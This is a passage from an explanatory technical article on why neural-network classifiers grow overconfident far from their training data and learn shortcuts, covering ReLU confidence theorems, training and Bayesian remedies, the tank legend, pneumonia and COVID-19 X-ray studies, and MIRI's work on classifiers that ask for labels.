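As a positive number α grows, the point α*x* moves outward along the ray from the origin through the input *x*. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

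In that last region, the score of class *k* at the point α*x* is

α(v<sub>k</sub>·x) + a<sub>k</sub>,

where v<sub>k</sub> is the list of weights for class *k* in this region and a<sub>k</sub> is its constant. The gap between the best class and any rival is α times a fixed positive number, plus a constant, so it grows linearly. With two classes, softmax converts the gap into a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap)). If the constants are zero and the gap is 1 at some point in the region, the confidence there is 73%. Five times as far from the origin, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. Ten times as far, it is 99.995%. With more classes, the same happens to the gap with every rival, and the confidence approaches 100%.

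The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, and it excludes the rare directions in which the two highest-scoring classes tie. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates the first condition, and they leave open how training could enforce a violation. The proof does not depend on the correct label or on the last region containing a training example.

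### Inputs with valid pixel values

The theorem applies to inputs scaled up without limit, but pixel values have a maximum. If an image's brightest pixel is at half the maximum, the image can be scaled up by at most a factor of two. For images, the theorem therefore only suggests what might happen, and measurements are needed to show whether it does.

Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and found the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values for a network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum, which made the images valid again. Each network still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of these images. The images are strange, though, because a factor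 of 8.1 leaves about 88% of the values at full brightness.

Hein and colleagues also tested less extreme noise, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 83% on these images and 95% on real test images. For MNIST, the figures were 46% and 99%. Within the valid pixel range, then, confidence does not simply rise with distance from the data. Average confidence on noise was still far above the 10% that would be appropriate for an input that belongs to none of ten classes.

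Hein and colleagues also changed each pixel of the noise images by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise confidence as much as possible. Average confidence rose to 100% for all four networks, and the images still looked like noise.

### Adjusting the output

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, a gap of 10 counts as a gap of 1, and the confidence drops from 99.995% to 73%. But the gap still grows linearly with distance, so an input ten times as far away gets 99.995% again. Engineers usually choose the temperature on validation data, which contain no inputs that far away.

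A *reject option*, which makes the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, fails for the same reason. Even if the threshold is 99.9%, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number will raise the classifier's confidence above it.

Combining several networks is more promising, because two networks that are each certain of a different class average out at 50% for each class. However, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several more complex measures of uncertainty, including ones that combine the predictions of multiple ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values as inputs move farther from the data. The thesis concludes that methods based on these measures share the problem. Nguyen and colleagues had already averaged the predictions of three ImageNet networks of different designs. After 4,000 generations, their search found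 images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Radial basis function networks

Some classifiers become less confident far from the data. A *radial basis function network* stores a set of examples and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ × distance<sup>2</sup>), one for each example. The distance is between the input and that example, and γ controls how quickly the example's influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every term is nearly zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each class about the same confidence.

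Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. With *K* classes, each confidence is within ε of 1/*K* if the distance *r* to the nearest stored example satisfies

r<sup>2</sup> ≥ (1 ÷ γ) × ln(A ÷ ln(1 + Kε)),

where *A* measures how much the weights of any two classes differ in total. With ten classes, γ = 1 and *A* = 100, every confidence is between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of 2.6. Doubling *A* only increases this to 2.8, because the exponential falls so fast.

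Few people use these networks on images, probably because the networks depend on the distance between raw pixel values. Moving a handwritten 7 two pixels to the left changes many pixels but not the digit, so a new 7 may be far from every stored 7. The network will then give low confidence to many ordinary digits if γ is large, and respond to inputs that have little to do with digits if γ is small. A deep network can learn features that change little when the digit moves, but if those features come from ReLU layers with ordinary linear scores on top, the theorem applies again.

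### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues propose two ways to train an ordinary network for lower confidence away from the data. In *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of blurred noise images. For these, the loss is the logarithm of the network's highest confidence, which is lowest when all classes get equal confidence. *Adversarial confidence enhanced training* (ACET) searches for the change of up to 0.3 per pixel that makes the network most confident about each noise image, then trains the network to be less confident on the changed image. It is adversarial training's counterpart for noise images and takes about as much computation.

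The table gives the test error and the average confidence in percent. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, CEDA and ACET, in that order. "Searched noise" is noise altered to raise the confidence, using a longer search than the one in training.

| Tested on | Trained on MNIST | Trained on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 3.5 / 3.5 / 3.5 | 8.9 / 8.9 / 8.4 | 32.0 / 32.7 / 32.2 |
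| Own test images | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 / 98 | 95 / 95 / 95 | 75 / 73 / 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 65 / 37 / 24 | – | – | – |
| EMNIST letters | 82 / 79 / 75 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 (grey for MNIST) | 49 / 11 / 10 | 73 / 55 / 44 | – | 56 / 55 / 53 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 73 / 53 / 41 | 76 / 76 / 76 | – |
| SVHN | – | – | 80 / 33 / 26 | 57 / 29 / 23 |
| Classroom photographs | – | 72 / 36 / 15 | 74 / 74 / 75 | 59 / 58 / 55 |
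| Selected ImageNet classes | – | 73 / 57 / 37 | 76 / 75 / 74 | 53 / 50 / 49 |
| Noise | 46 / 10 / 10 | 72 / 10 / 10 | 83 / 10 / 10 | 61 / 1 / 1 |
| Searched noise | 100 / 10 / 16 | 100 / 95 / 10 | 100 / 99 / 11 | 100 / 99 / 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 100 / 99 / 85 | 100 / 100 / 37 | 100 / 100 / 63 | 100 / 100 / 86 |

Test error hardly differs among the three networks, so an engineer could not use it to choose between them. CEDA reduces confidence on plain noise to chance level, but on datasets other than MNIST, a short search around the noise finds inputs on which confidence is almost as high as before. ACET prevents this and also lowers confidence on adversarial examples, even though the network never trained on any. Hein and colleagues find this surprising because adversarial examples, unlike the training noise, are close to real images.

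Neither method helps much when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 is about 75% confident on photographs of classrooms, with or without training on noise. On images of house numbers, however, training on noise lowers its confidence from 80% to 26%. Lower confidence on noise is therefore poor evidence that a network will have low confidence on a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

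ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them as well. For CIFAR-10, the median factor by which noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence was 45 with ACET and 8 without it. For CIFAR-100, the factor was 9.9 with or without ACET. After the pixel values were reset to the valid range, the SVHN network still gave more than half of the images over 95% confidence.

### Guaranteed low confidence

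Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, made such a change by adding two models that estimate how common an input is. One estimates its density among the training images and the other among unrelated images. If *r* is the first density divided by the second and there are *M* classes, the confidence with equal weighting is at most

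(1 + M*r*) ÷ (M(1 + *r*)).

With ten classes, confidence can reach at most 99% for an input that is 100 times as common among the training images as among the unrelated images. The limit is 55% if the input is equally common in both, and 11% if it is 100 times as common among the unrelated images. The predicted class does not change, because the second model adds the same amount to every class.

Each density model is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps, similar to those in a radial basis function network. Meinke and Hein make the bumps for unrelated images at least twice as wide as the widest bump for training images. Far from the data, the wide bumps fade more slowly, so *r* goes to zero and the confidence provably goes to 1/*M*. The bumps use a distance that accounts for how strongly images vary in each direction, because Meinke and Hein consider ordinary pixel distance a relatively poor measure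 for images.

They also get an upper limit on the confidence within a whole ball around a given input. For 200 noise images per data set, they calculated a ball in which their classifier's confidence was at most 1.1 times chance, then searched each ball for an input on which other classifiers were highly confident. A classifier failed if its confidence somewhere in the ball exceeded its median confidence on real test images. An ordinary network failed every time on all five data sets, while ACET failed in at most 3.5% of cases. The new classifier could not fail because the balls came from its own guarantee, so the comparison is more informative about the other methods.

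The method needs a sample of unrelated images for training. Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They report no loss of accuracy. This is nearly true for four of their data sets, where the test error rose by at most 0.2 percentage points, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

### Uncertainty about the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trace the overconfidence to the use of a single setting of the weights. Many settings fit the training data about equally well. They give similar scores near the data but very different scores far away. A *Bayesian* method assigns a probability to each setting and averages the predictions. With two classes and a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, the average is close to what softmax would give for a gap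 of

average gap ÷ √(1 + (π ÷ 8) × variance of the gap).

Far from the data, the average and standard deviation of the gap both grow in proportion to the distance. If both are 1 at some point, the confidence there is 70%. Ten times as far away, both are 10 and the confidence is 83%, compared with 99.995% if the gap were 10 with no spread. The confidence never rises much above 83%, however great the distance. If the standard deviation is five times the average gap, the confidence levels off at 58%.

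In the earlier example with data on a line, a Bayesian method would leave the second weight as uncertain as it was before training, so moving an input off the line would increase the variance of its score.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved for two classes that treating only the last layer in this way is enough. The method works on a network that is already trained and, with two classes, does not move its decision boundary. An engineer has to choose the initial uncertainty of the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues advise against choosing it with validation data alone, since those points are all close to the training data, and they also use noise images.

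They tested the method with more than two classes on noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives average confidence in percent, with confidence on real test images in brackets.

| Data set | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 (99.2) | 99.9 (98.4) | 55.6 (92.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 (97.1) | 17.4 (92.8) | 61.8 (86.5) |
| SVHN | 98.7 (98.5) | 27.5 (93.2) | 62.4 (90.8) |
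| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 (81.2) | 5.9 (74.6) | 37.1 (73.4) |

The last-layer version works well on three data sets but fails on MNIST, which does not fit the paper's statement that all its Bayesian methods perform well on such inputs. Making all layers Bayesian helps on MNIST, but predicting the CIFAR-10 test set then took 151 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for a Bayesian last layer. Confidence on real images also falls, sometimes by a lot. In a test with two MNIST digits, it fell from 99.9% to 79.4%.

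### Normalisation layers and transformers

Many newer networks, including the transformers behind current language models, contain *layer normalisation*. This operation subtracts the average of a layer's signals from each signal and divides the result by their standard deviation. The signals 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do 100, 200 and 300. Multiplying the input by a large number therefore no longer multiplies the scores. (Batch normalisation does not help in the same way. After training, it multiplies and shifts each signal by fixed numbers, so a ReLU network with batch normalisation is still affine in each region.)

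Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed limit however far the input is from the data. Without one, this average grows without limit for some training sets. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers, squared-error loss and training to convergence. It needs the training assumptions because some weights fit the data perfectly but still produce arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalisation.

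The predicted difference appeared in experiments with small networks. The networks learned to predict a structural property of proteins from other measurements, using only proteins with a small surface area, and were then tested on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation among the large proteins, compared with 31% for the same network without it. On small proteins the two were almost equal, at about 60% and 58%.

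Confidence can still be high when the scores are limited. If the limit allows a gap of 10 between the scores of two classes, the confidence can be 99.995%. Ziomek and colleagues extend their result to more architectures, including some with attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different parts of the input. The extended result requires the network to start with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, and it also limits the size of the output rather than the confidence. There appears to be no proof that a transformer classifier of ordinary width has low confidence far from its training data.

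Ziomek and colleagues also cite 2023 experiments by Katie Kang and colleagues, in which networks with high-dimensional inputs tended towards a constant output on unfamiliar data, with or without layer normalisation. This was the constant output that gives the lowest error on the training set. For a classifier with equally common classes, that would mean equal confidence in each class, whereas confidence rises far along a ray. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible because, in very many dimensions, an input can be unlike the training data without being large enough for the scores to grow. This may also help explain why plain noise got lower confidence than real images in the experiments by Hein and colleagues.

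Layer normalisation seems to restrain confidence in language models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that work without it. In the medium-sized model, the entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which means the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. The average difference between confidence and accuracy rose from probably 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019 but gives its range as 0.018 to 0.020). Neurons that normally regulate the model's confidence had lost most of their effect. The comparison does not test inputs far from the training data.

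Artificial images provide a more direct test. *In or Out?* (2023) tested a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image like tokens, on several kinds of noise, stripes and plain colours. It measured how often the softmax confidence was high enough for an image to be accepted as familiar. The transformer accepted none of the Gaussian noise images, but it failed seven of the tests, and in the worst of them it accepted 43.8% of the images.

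## Tank photographs and chest X-rays: two properties that always vary together

Anyone who looks at a noise image can tell that a classifier's output for it is meaningless. People can't tell this just by looking when an image combines familiar properties in a way the training set never did, such as a blue 3 when every 3 in the training set was red. In cases like this, though, they can name the direction in which the data do not vary.

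### The tank story

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells the best-known example, in which the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well with so little training data that the researchers grew suspicious. They discovered that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness.

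Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the story there is different. The network looks for tanks hidden in a wood, and the researchers notice the problem only when it fails on new pictures. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions. The tanks appear on sunny days in some and on cloudy days in others, and the network may instead rely on the time of day or how the film was developed. In one version, set in the Gulf War, unmanned tanks do nothing in sunshine and fire wildly in haze.

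None of these versions can be traced to a report of the experiment. The story most likely began with an audience member's question. The forum post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes an email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin about a talk he attended in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier. The speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he doesn't mention anyone checking this.

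An Army project in the early 1960s did try to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report on the same research describes a step that removes absolute brightness from the pictures. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the famous failure probably never happened.

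The page also argues that a modern network is unlikely to make this exact mistake. Engineers often standardise image brightness, train on brightened and darkened copies, and start from a network that can already recognise a thousand kinds of object. A heat map of the influential pixels would also show if the network was ignoring the tank. The page accepts that biased data sets exist but considers the danger exaggerated. It cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a car classifier's score fell from 57% on its own data set to 36% on another, which is a large drop but far from total failure.

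### Two properties on one line

Whether or not it happened, the story makes a good worked example. Let *t* be +1 for a Soviet tank and −1 for an American one, and let *b* be +1 for a sunny day and −1 for a cloudy one. In every training and validation picture, *t* = *b*. Now take a classifier with the score

score = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*b*,

where a positive score means "Soviet" and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the tank itself counts. Because *t* and *b* are equal in the data, the score is simply *t* for any *a*, and every such classifier is right on every validation picture. For a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, the score is *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1, whose sign depends on *a*.

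| *a* | Soviet tank, sunny | American tank, cloudy | Soviet tank, cloudy | American tank, sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.7 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +1 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If we plot *t* against *b*, the data occupy two points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), on a line through the origin. The off-manifold direction is (1, −1), towards Soviet tanks under cloud. The weights (*a*, 1 − *a*) equal (½, ½) plus (*a* − ½) times (1, −1). The second part multiplies *t* − *b*, which is zero on all the data, so it is a leftover weight like those in the flat-subspace example.

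The remedies for leftover weights do not work here. Weight decay would shrink the second part to zero and leave *a* = ½, which gives a Soviet tank on a cloudy day a score of 0. The type of tank depends on the off-manifold direction as much as on the direction along the line, so ignoring the off-manifold direction is not the sensible guess it was for a stray pixel in the corner of a digit. The training pictures also do not show which of the two properties the Army cares about.

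### Why training tends to favour brightness

A real network receives pixels rather than *t* and *b*. A single neuron can compute brightness by adding up the pixels, but to recognise a Soviet tank, the network has to combine edges into turrets and treads at any position and from any angle. Suppose that early in training its internal signals are ±10 for brightness and ±1 for the type of tank. If the weights on these signals start at zero, each training step changes the brightness weight ten times as much as the tank weight. The score of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day is then proportional to 1 × 1 − 10 × 10 = −99, so brightness decides the answer.

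The network could still improve its tank detector later, but only slowly. With the logistic loss, an example has less effect on the weights the better its score already fits its label. Once brightness alone produces scores of 4 in the right direction, the training signal that could improve the tank detector is 28 times weaker than at the start.

*Simplicity bias* is this tendency of training to find easy rules first and keep relying on them. Taylor and colleagues say we should expect a classifier to separate its data by a very simple boundary such as brightness. *Shortcut learning* means relying on a rule that works on data from the training source but has no lasting connection to the task. Which rule is easiest depends on the network and on how engineers prepare the images. Standardising both signals to the same size would restore the tie in the example, and standardising the brightness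 of every picture would remove brightness as a clue, though perhaps not the shadows.

### The tank story made real

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI deliberately recreated the problem in an Alignment Forum post. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days, then fine-tuned CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained on images and their captions, to tell the two groups apart. In a sample of 30 training pictures ordered by the classifier's certainty, every tank came before every empty forest.

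They then ran the classifier on unlabelled pictures in which tanks and bright weather went together less consistently. In a random sample of 30, the clear division was gone, and most pictures in the half that the classifier rated more tank-like had no tank.

This is some evidence against the claim that modern networks are immune to this failure, because the classifier started from a network with extensive general training. But Leask and colleagues chose the pictures to produce the failure, and they do not mention training on brightened or darkened copies. Their post gives no accuracy figures. They also infer from the pictures that the classifier used brightness, without a separate test such as darkening a picture of a tank.

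### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Medical imaging provides documented cases. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to labels drawn from the radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

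They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on data from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
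|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared each network's score on new images from its own source with its scores on images from elsewhere. The outside score was significantly lower in three of five comparisons. The network trained on both sources had the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815. At a threshold that detects 95% of pneumonia cases, it would wrongly flag 29% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled test set and 77% of those from Indiana.

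### How a random split hid the shortcut

The score of 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images. AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and the pooled score is higher because it also includes pairs from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others come from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would therefore order about 73% of all pairs correctly and about 2% incorrectly. The remaining 25% are ties, which count as half correct. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked nearly all the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

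Zech and colleagues put all of each patient's images into only one of the training, validation and test sets, which prevents a network from scoring well by recognising patients. But a random split of patients gives every set the same mixture of hospitals and the same link between hospital and disease, so a network that relies on this link does as well on the test images as on the training images.

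Unlike the tank pictures, these test data contained counterexamples, such as thousands of pneumonia-free images from Mount Sinai, so scoring each hospital separately was enough to show that the pooled score overstated the network's ability. The score dropped to 0.815 in Indiana, but this is still higher than the network's score within either of the two hospitals it was trained on, so there is little sign that it read lungs worse in Indiana. The Indiana score is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

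### What the pneumonia networks could detect

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify where an image came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. They divided the NIH images into a 7-by-7 grid and found that, on average, 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians put a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most of the other squares also contained clues.

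A network could even tell which of two Mount Sinai departments an X-ray came from, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images from portable scanners. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of images) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network trained and tested at a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

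To test whether networks use such differences, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each source varied between groups.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC on the two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
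| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates are equal, the source is useless as a clue and the two scores agree. As the rates diverge, the internal score rises and the Indiana score tends to fall. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the 95% intervals for the Indiana scores are wide and overlap. Still, an engineer who picked the training set with the highest internal score would have picked the one whose network did worst in Indiana.

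### COVID-19 detectors

The correlation between image source and label was imperfect in the pneumonia data but often perfect in early research on COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that several teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. They call this *worst-case confounding*. As with the tanks, every systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. Scoring each source separately doesn't show whether a classifier relies on these differences, because each source contains only one class.

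DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design. They combined 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with negative images from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. For comparison, they built a seemingly better data set from Spain's Valencia region, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from one hospital. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on one data set and tested them on both.

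The networks trained on the first data set did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Valencia images. (If performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, losing half would lower an AUC near 1 to about 0.75.) The networks trained on the Valencia images also did well on new images from their own data set and poorly on the other, so taking images from a single region was not enough to prevent shortcuts.

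DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the drop, and the gap remained in both tests. In one, they tried two simpler networks, which might have generalised better. In the other, they counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. They did this because the task might have differed between the datasets, since images that scientists choose for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than images of everyone with a positive laboratory test.

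They then looked for the shortcuts directly. *Saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's answer, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the side markers, printed arrows, image edges and diaphragm. The researchers also trained a *generative adversarial network* to make negative images look positive and the reverse. This kind of system combines a network that makes images with a second network trained to detect the fakes. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

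Maps and generated pictures can mislead, so the most convincing test was to edit the X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, but the wider audit covered hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*.

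There is little sign that the shortcuts harmed patients. In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave called clinical use of these models "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one such model, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### Testing in other hospitals

Testing every medical classifier on images from hospitals that supplied no training data would have exposed the problem in both studies, but it catches only shortcuts that stop working in the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals too. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training hospitals and the new ones, it raises the external score without any information from the lungs.

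Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung could do well in every hospital. But it would miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most because nobody has treated them yet.

Another option is to check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that are each designed to detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images, the data contain that shortcut. The paper found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an openly available dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three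 could still contain other shortcuts, because each network detects only the property it was designed for.

The problem persisted after the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable models a year after COVID-19 appeared. It warns that adding data does not necessarily help, which fits the rise to 0.931 when Zech and colleagues pooled data from two hospital systems. Its remedy is free software that screens large collections of X-rays and suggests images for a person to check. Screening can remove known problems before training, but a team would still have to test the finished classifier in new hospitals to see whether the screening had worked.

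### A classifier that asks

All these checks depend on a person suspecting the right property or finding the right hospital. Taylor and colleagues would prefer a classifier that detects without help that its training set has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and queries a person about them. They call the problem of building one *inductive ambiguity identification*.

The approach they describe in most detail is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns every input a probability of belonging to the class. One of them is assumed to be correct. For each new input, the learner can give a probability, but it loses the game if that probability is off by more than a small amount ε. It can instead output the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and see a label from a person. It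 aims never to lose and to output ⊥ only a limited number of times.

A learner can do this by keeping every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answering only when they all agree to within ε. In the tank example, one hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank, and another is that the user cares about brightness. They agree on every training picture but disagree on an American tank in sunshine. The learner asks about that picture, and the person answers "American", which eliminates the brightness hypothesis. With *N* hypotheses and error-free labels, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner needs at most *N* − 1 questions. It needs more if the labels are partly random, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains that it can still succeed with high probability if the set of hypotheses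 is small, or linear with few dimensions.

For almost any new image, some settings of a neural network's weights fit all the training labels but disagree about the new image, so a learner that considered every setting would request labels for almost every image. Its requests could also be trivial. A learner that relies on brightness might request labels for plain grey rectangles to find out how bright a Soviet tank has to be. The person would answer "no tank" each time, and the learner would end up labelling only very bright pictures as Soviet tanks. A useful request has to distinguish between two interpretations of the labels, such as brightness and type of tank, instead of refining one of them.

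Limiting the learner to simple hypotheses would reduce the number of questions, but it might exclude the correct hypothesis. Suppose its only hypotheses are based on brightness and film grain, and the Soviet pictures are both brighter and grainier. Both hypotheses will then classify a clear picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day as "American", so the learner will give a wrong answer without asking. KWIK learning assumes that the correct hypothesis is in the set, which MIRI regards as one of the method's main problems. Taylor and colleagues mention an extension that relaxes this assumption, but even with linear hypotheses, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

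A Bayesian classifier faces a similar difficulty. If it has a variable for how much light levels matter, the tank pictures leave that variable uncertain, so the classifier is rightly unsure about cloudy Soviet tanks. Taylor and colleagues say that having the right variables is the hard part. For example, the Bayesian last layer that Kristiadi and colleagues proposed can be uncertain only about features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers measure brightness and do not detect turrets, the last layer cannot represent the possibility that turrets are what distinguishes the tanks.

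MIRI's own work replaces the requirement of a correct hypothesis with a weaker one. Suppose the learner gives each possible rule *f* a starting probability Q(*f*), while P(*f*) is the unknown probability it ought to have. MIRI assumes that

Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*) ÷ *k* for every *f*,

so the learner may underrate a rule by at most a factor of *k*. Early results suggested that a learner could then do well and avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some settings. The assumption still fails if the learner gives no probability at all to rules about turrets.

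Leask and colleagues' algorithm used unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier that fitted the same labels, then picked out the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. A person could tell from two of these pictures which classifier had found the tanks, and that classifier also sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly. The post leaves the description of the method to a later paper, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work on other tasks. It also requires unlabelled pictures in which the correlation does not hold. For the COVID-19 data, someone would first have to collect negative X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the positive ones.

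*Conservative concepts* are a more cautious alternative that doesn't require an answer from anyone. The classifier learns to accept only inputs that resemble typical examples in every respect, including respects that may not matter. In MIRI's example, a conservative classifier of sandwiches might reject some good ones but would not accept a toxic one. A conservative classifier of Soviet tanks would accept only Soviet tanks in sunshine. This is safe if a false positive is the more harmful mistake, as it would be for a weapon that fires on Soviet tanks. But a conservative pneumonia detector would miss sick patients whose X-rays came from an unfamiliar scanner. In a hospital it would be safer to be conservative about classifying patients as healthy, and then every patient from the new scanner would need a second look.

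## Networks with the same validation score that behave differently elsewhere

Two rules fit the tank pictures equally well, so the data don't determine which one a classifier learns. In practice, that depends partly on the *random seed*, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Engineers usually treat the seed as irrelevant because changing it barely changes the validation score.

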